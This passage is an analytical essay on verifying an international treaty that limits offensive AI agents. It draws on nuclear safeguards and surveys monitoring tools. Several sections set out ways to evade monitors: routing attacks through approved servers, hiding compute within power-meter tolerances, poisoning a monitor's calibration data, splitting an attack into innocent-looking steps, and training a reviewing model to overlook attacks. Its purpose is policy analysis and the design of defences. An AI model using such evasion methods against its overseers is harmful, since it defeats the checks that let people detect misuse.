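N is the total number of records, d is the number of violations among them, β is the accepted chance of missing every violation, and n is the number of records the inspector has to read. If the inspector reads a fraction n/N of the records, the chance of missing any particular violation is 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all d of them is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

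Suppose an inspector has 1,000 records and accepts a 5% chance of missing every violation (β = 0.05). If there are ten violations, the inspector has to read about 259 records, because 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 259. If there is only one, the inspector has to read 950, because 1,000 × (1 − 0.05) = 950.

| Violations among 1,000 records | Records to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
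| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |

Krieger and Burr point out in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula approximates an exact calculation. The error is small here, since a more precise version in the manual gives 258 records for ten violations instead of 259.

Small samples work well for nuclear material because a thief has to take a lot of it. In one of the manual's examples, a store has 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium in powder. Stealing 8 kilograms would mean emptying about 21 of them, so an inspector who checks 48 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is empty. Spreading the theft among several parts of the plant leaves the overall chance of detection about the same.

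An enforcer that commits one offensive act might leave only one incriminating record, depending on what counts as a record. A break-in could produce fifty log entries. If an inspector would recognise any of them as part of an attack, reading 59 entries out of 1,000 would probably be enough. But defensive agents also connect to servers, list their files and copy one. If only one of the fifty entries reveals the attack, the inspector would again have to read 950.

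Software could read all of the records, which would remove the sampling problem, but the formula would still assume that whoever examines a violation recognises it. A reviewer who recognises offensive actions only half the time has a 50% chance of missing a single violation even after reading everything.

### False alarms

An inspector can also mistake a defensive action for an offensive one. Suppose an enforcer's agents carry out 100,000 actions in a year, of which ten are offensive. Inspectors run software that flags 99% of offensive actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will probably flag all ten offensive actions, along with about 1,000 others, so about one flagged action in a hundred is offensive. A team that investigated four flagged actions every working day would need about a year to check them all.

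An enforcer that had done nothing wrong would also set off about 1,000 alarms, so inspectors could learn almost nothing from the total. They could make the software less sensitive, so that it wrongly flagged, say, only one innocent action in 10,000 but caught just half of the offensive ones. Inspectors would then have about fifteen alarms to investigate, a third of them real, and would miss five offensive actions.

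Nuclear accounts don't balance perfectly either, because every measurement has some error. But an inspector who doubts a figure can weigh the container again. To resolve an alarm about an agent, inspectors would often have to ask the enforcer why the agent acted as it did. A truthful answer might reveal how the enforcer finds rogue agents, and a dishonest enforcer could use that risk as an excuse not to answer.

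Unresolved alarms could also do political damage. Panda and McKeon advise people designing verification to avoid worst-case thinking, although they acknowledge that governments find this hard when the stakes are high. A non-holder that already feared an enforcer could treat every open alarm as an attack. Instead of publishing every alarm, inspectors might do better to publish only the cases they had investigated and the number still open.

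### How much doubt is tolerable

A state that diverts one kilogram of plutonium has broken its agreement but is still well short of the IAEA's significant quantity. Even a state with enough plutonium needs time to turn it into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Inspectors who discover the diversion within that time can raise the alarm before the state has a bomb.

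An AI agent could achieve an offensive goal with a single act, such as shutting down a power grid or stealing the design of another country's defences. Many other offensive acts would be far less serious. For example, looking around a badly protected office computer is a breach, but one that few governments would consider grounds for war.

Inspectors could concentrate on the operations that could do the most harm. If 60 of an enforcer's 1,000 operations involved foreign systems, inspectors could examine all 60 and a sample of the other 940, mainly to check that the enforcer had labelled them honestly. The enforcer would still have a good chance of hiding a single operation by mislabelling it.

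Past treaties never offered certainty. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance, and its example of a routine check on fresh reactor fuel has a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. Some agreements between Washington and Moscow had no on-site inspections, so each side relied on satellites and presumably spies.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well such arrangements had worked. The strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, limits on US and Russian weapons, and nuclear test bans had no known major failures and detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. Weaker systems did worse. The IAEA missed secret plants in Iraq and elsewhere, although in each case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a bomb.

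This record is encouraging, but nobody can count violations that remain secret. It also comes from systems that dealt with materials, missiles and explosions, and Baker's optimism about AI concerns the training of large models on specialised chips. The record is little evidence of whether inspectors could recognise an offensive use of an agent that an enforcer was entitled to run.

The superpowers could tolerate some doubt partly because each could still retaliate. Jervis argues more generally that states trust others more easily when they can survive being cheated. Non-holders would have given up their agents, so a 5% chance of missing a serious attack might be too high for them, even though the IAEA's manual used the same figure in its examples.

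Non-holders could ask for stricter inspection, but they could also make a missed attack less harmful. A country whose power stations have manual controls, whose hospitals keep offline copies of their records, and whose networks have good defensive AI services can more safely wait for an inspector's report. An enforcer that opposed such precautions would give non-holders reason to doubt its intentions.

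## Can enforcers be inspected without exposing their secrets?

The records that would show why an enforcer's agent broke into a hospital's server would also reveal the software flaw it used and the clue that led it to the rogue agent. A rival could use the same flaw, and whoever built the rogue agent could make sure the next one left no such clue. Even an honest enforcer would therefore have a reason to keep inspectors from seeing the evidence they most need.

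### How much openness an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem with two states. One might secretly arm, and the other can reward it for not arming or respond with war or an arms race. Inspection makes secret arming easier to detect, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

Let τ be the chance, in any one period, that inspectors detect an attempt to arm. The inspected state will refrain from secret arming only if

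δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within the period, k is its cost, and G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who is caught. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because future gains count for slightly less than present ones. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides a war or an arms race, which is also the most the other state can offer as a reward. The left side of the formula is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons or because it fails and inspectors detect it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

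τ_min is the lowest τ that satisfies the formula. If S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, and we ignore the discount on the future, inspectors need about a 44% chance of detecting an attempt. If G rises to 80, they need about a 67% chance.

Openness also has an upper limit, τ_max, which is the highest τ that satisfies

1 + δW(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what the inspecting state could expect from a war or an arms race, given what its inspectors had seen, so it rises with τ. R is what the inspected state could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly. The 1 is the value at stake in the current period, and the right side is the value at stake over all periods. If the two states could together expect more than this total from breaking the agreement, no division of the benefits would satisfy both.

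When spying alone can't detect cheating well enough, an agreement is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. Inspection has to reveal at least τ_min, the amount needed to deter cheating, but no more than τ_max, beyond which the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always be enough to deter cheating, however tempting it was. The obstacle is therefore the other secrets that inspectors would see. A ban on producing nuclear material might require visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons might require visits to many military bases, where inspectors would see much more.

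Both limits are unfavorable for an enforcer. An offensive operation could succeed in an afternoon and gain a great deal, which raises τ_min. The logs that would show any misuse would also reveal the enforcer's detection methods and their gaps, which lowers τ_max. Unlike a fort, a trap for rogue agents may stop working once the enemy has seen it. The model also leaves out third parties, such as the makers of rogue agents, who could profit from a leak. And it assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, though alarms about agents would often be false.

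The upper limit depends on who is inspecting. Other enforcers would be best able to understand the agents, but they would also be the most dangerous inspectors to admit, because they could use a list of an enforcer's weaknesses the same day. A non-holder could do little harm with the list unless it sold or lost it.

Coe and Vaynman's main modern case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. An enforcer that turned inspectors away might likewise be hiding something other than a violation. But the suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years and planned to resume its weapons work once sanctions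 ended.

### What better analysis gives away

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, is more doubtful, because AI that is better at finding violations is also better at working out things nobody agreed to disclose.

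Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs. A series of confirmations with no other details could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. A rival could also store the data and study it later with better AI, so a government has to consider what its rivals may eventually be able to infer.

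Daley expects this problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear, so a better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

Daley's remedy is "filterability". The system should separate the answer from the secret, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they see by accident. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers should also test what repeated questions reveal. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, because 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). An enforcer would want the treaty to fix the questions in advance.

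Cryptography can limit a leak without eliminating it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a scheme for proving how an AI company processed a request, and lists what the proofs still reveal, including when the company updates its model. A rival would probably like to know when an enforcer had updated its agents. But if the leaks are listed, governments can at least negotiate over them.

They would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from seismologists. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

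### Three questions about a sealed container

Nuclear engineers have already built something like Daley's filter. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent inspection. The two governments' voluntary-offer agreements could not guarantee permanence because they included a right of withdrawal. The plutonium was also in secret forms, and Article I of the NPT barred both governments from helping others learn to make a weapon.

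*The Trilateral Initiative* is an insider's account by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project. The participants first looked for an instrument that could measure an object freely without picking up anything secret, but found none. They decided instead to make the secret measurements behind an "information barrier", which would let out only a pass or a fail.

*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) lists three questions the equipment would answer: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed mass. One detector measured gamma rays to identify the plutonium and check that it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Another counted neutrons to help calculate the mass. Inspectors outside the box saw a green light for yes or a red one for no, and opening the box disabled it.

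The lights would not have shown whether an object really was a warhead or part of one. Shea explains that the participants chose not to establish this because doing so would have put more secrets at risk. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium that had never been in a warhead could have passed. This was acceptable because the aim was to lock up plutonium, not to count warheads.

By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing a model text. But in 2002 the participants declared the work a success, closed it, and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records that those negotiations never took place. Shea blames the new Bush and Putin administrations for this outcome. The Bush administration rejected the list of disarmament steps from the 2000 NPT review conference, which included support for the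 project, and the Putin administration was less keen on the project than its predecessor. A separate Russian-American agreement on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away.

The project ended for political reasons, but its technical work was less complete than its final report implied. The report, which Shea quotes, found no technical problem that would prevent verification. Mayhew describes unsettled arguments about cost, about when plutonium counted as beyond recovery, and about who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would examine it by secret methods and might alter it or never return it. If the host supplied it, the IAEA would have to worry that it always indicated a pass. The participants agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had done so.

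Political support for the project lasted six years, but American and Russian scientists carried on after it ended. In 2009, thirteen years after the project began, they demonstrated a prototype to the satisfaction of Russian security officials.

The problem would be harder for enforcers because they would be opening up agents in daily use, whereas the two governments were offering material they no longer wanted. Instruments can also identify plutonium by its radiation, but there is no comparable signature for defensive intent.

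### Tools for inspecting AI

Baker and colleagues sort the AI equivalents into six layers: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure power and the like, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully built, could detect violations by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but expect that states could get around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems.

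MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also finds that most methods need years of research. It adds that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, although an enforcer with secrets would be especially reluctant to allow it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is more optimistic about data centres, arguing that verification there is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, found that many of the methods were still not ready for use at scale.

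| Tool | What goes in | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Escorted visits | Whether the site matches its description and its agents are isolated | Whatever the host may cover | Usable now |
| Chip inventory | Counts, cameras, perhaps signals from the chips | How much computing power is where | What the chips are doing | Counting usable now; location signals need safer chips |
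| Attestation | A signed record of the software a chip loaded | Whether the approved agent is running | The agent's weights, code and data | On some chips, but weak against states |
| Network monitoring | Fingerprints of all traffic | Whether the enforcer later alters its records | The traffic itself | Designs and early pilots |
| Re-running samples | Chosen records, in a sealed room | Whether the declared work really ran | Everything except the verdict | Early pilots |
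| Power sensors | Measurements of electric current | Roughly what kind of work is running, and how much | Instructions and results | Laboratory tests |
| Protected whistleblowers | What staff know | Possibly anything, including motives | Whatever staff don't know or report | Usable now, effect uncertain |

#### Visits and chip counts

Managed access suits simple physical checks, such as testing whether agents are isolated. But visitors also see things they did not come to check, and Daley warns that details such as how the chips are connected could show how a laboratory organises its most valuable work.

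MIRI's survey suggests that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also report its own position by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Inspectors would then not need to enter the building, and they might learn only the chip's general location. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

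Neither method finds a data centre that nobody has declared, and most of the other technical tools would miss it too.

#### Attestation

Some chips can sign a fingerprint, or hash, of the software they have loaded. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. An inspector who has the approved agent's hash can therefore check that the chip is running that agent, without seeing the agent's software.

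The inspector has to trust the chip's maker and whoever manages its keys. A Chinese inspector checking American agents on American chips might reasonably refuse to trust either. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, recommends giving up on complex chips that two rival states would both trust. One reason is that researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing its chemical composition without altering its layout, and this kind of sabotage is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

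Scale is another limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that the relevant security features did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips. Participants in the May workshop also found them unsuited to the largest models, but were more optimistic about proving which version of a model is running, partly because companies want this themselves as protection against tampering. Anthropic has promised a prototype.

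Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. They prove mathematically that a computation took place as described, and reveal little or nothing else about it. Producing a proof has usually taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the original computation, but researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years.

#### Network records and re-running

Cankaya's own design combines network monitoring with re-running AI jobs. Devices on the cables fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. Both governments receive the fingerprints, while the enforcer keeps the traffic. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the enforcer must put the matching records into a sealed room inside its own data centre. Computers there check the records against the fingerprints, re-run the job, and compare the results. If everything matches,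 the inspectors learn only that the sample passed.

This would solve one of the main problems with action logs, which is that an enforcer could edit them. An altered record would no longer match its fingerprint, and a missing one would count as a failure.

The monitoring devices could themselves smuggle secrets out, for instance by slightly varying the timing of their signals. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that removes such hidden channels. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the cable, so each side can check the other's equipment. The gateway was still a design at the time, and they expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

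Engineers have begun to build parts of such systems. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. A basic difficulty with re-running is that the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes this problem.

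Cankaya's draft is an unfinished specification offered for criticism. It requires constant physical guarding and does not cover undeclared data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the draft on the LessWrong forum, acknowledges that undeclared data centres are "a very important, upstream problem".

#### Power sensors

A power meter is less intrusive, and two studies from November 2026 indicate what it can do. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. A program learned to recognize permitted activity (a model answering requests or the chip sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

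The program's accuracy depended on the recordings it learned from. It set its alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of AI training, or a minute and a half, the program completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator who cheated briefly while inspectors were setting up the program could therefore hide that form of training afterwards. The test also used a single chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt its methods to evade the program.

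*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The same job can take more or less energy depending on the number format, the data and the voltage. Suppose a declared job could plausibly use 100 to 140 units of energy. An operator who does it with 100 could use the other 40 for secret work, and the meter reading would still be consistent with the declared job.

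Researchers calculated that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. That is a worst case, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 41%. With the tightest extra checks, including re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still equal the capacity of about 5,900 chips, far more than a break-in needs.

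#### Whistleblowers

An enforcer's employees may know why it attacked a particular network, something no sensor could establish. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public reporting programmes, so that staff can report a violation without publishing everything else they know. An enforcer might accept a list of reportable matters, such as unapproved targets or altered logs.

Whistleblowers would be difficult to protect when the government is the suspect. They might need a way to contact the inspectors directly and somewhere safe to live afterwards. Baker and colleagues caution that the success of whistleblowing also depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If agents did most of the work, an offensive operation might involve only a few trusted officials, and nobody else would know enough to report it.

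### How much computing, or what it was for

Chip inventories and power sensors mainly measure the amount and kind of computing. Attestation and re-running can establish which agent ran and what it produced, but an unaltered copy of the approved agent can still attack a hospital. Non-holders would learn most about how enforcers use their agents from network records, whistleblowers, and any logs an enforcer opened under managed access.

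Cankaya does address how models are used, and treats a permitted model doing forbidden work as the hardest violation to detect. The sealed room could help if the treaty required approval for each target. Software inside could compare an agent's outgoing connections with the list of approved targets and report only whether they all matched. Inspectors would learn nothing about the flaw the agent used or the clue it followed, and the question would be almost as simple as those about plutonium.

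An enforcer could get round the list by routing an attack through an approved server, and it would not cover discoveries that officials exploited at home, such as weaknesses in cryptography.

Many other questions about use, such as what happened to the hospital's records, would need evidence from outside the room. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty with AI that designs drugs or assesses whether employees are fit for work, where checking a result takes a laboratory test or a physician's judgement. It cites earlier research showing that quick verification has limits in such cases even when privacy isn't required.

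### The inspectors' own AI

Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, too many for people to read, and would put "inspector agents" in the sealed room to help. Much of this work would not require AI as capable as the enforcer's. Ordinary software can compare a list of connections with a list of targets, and re-running a job requires the enforcer's own model but no judgement.

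A very capable agent could divide an attack into a long series of actions that each looked innocent. An inspector with a much weaker model could see every action and still miss the attack.

The weaker side would gain a little over time, because the fingerprints commit the enforcer to its records. Inspectors could re-examine those records years later with better AI, so an enforcer that wanted to cheat would have to guess what future software might detect. But the enforcer would have to keep its secrets on file all that time, and a country whose power grid had failed would want an answer sooner.

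The enforcer could supply the reviewing model. It would probably have the best one, but it could train the model to overlook certain attacks. A rival enforcer's model would search more thoroughly, but it might also pass secrets out through its verdicts. Cankaya notes that even a deliberate fault can leak one bit of information, and wants to limit how many faults inspectors may have. A model that anyone can download would be easier for everyone to examine, but the enforcer could practise against its own copy until it found attacks that the model missed.

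Cankaya would place at least three sets of computers in the sealed room, supplied by the enforcer, the inspectors and a third party, and release a verdict only if the computers agreed. This guards against a rigged computer but does not settle whose AI to use, because the computers would need to run the same model to produce the identical results required. MIRI's survey says an AI evaluator that both sides trusted would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in the technology.

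Non-holders could use a reviewer like this without breaking a ban on agents. It would read a fixed set of records, answer a fixed question and stop, which makes it a service in Drexler's sense. Enforcers might still refuse to give non-holders a copy, because a model that can recognise every kind of attack contains a lot of information about how to attack. If the reviewer ran only in the sealed room, non-holders would have to rely on an AI that they could not build or copy.

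They could test it by mixing records of invented attacks with real ones. Kimpson ran an equivalent test on the power monitor by giving it work known to be training. The test exposed one faulty version of the monitor, but not the one the operator had corrupted with a minute and a half of training.
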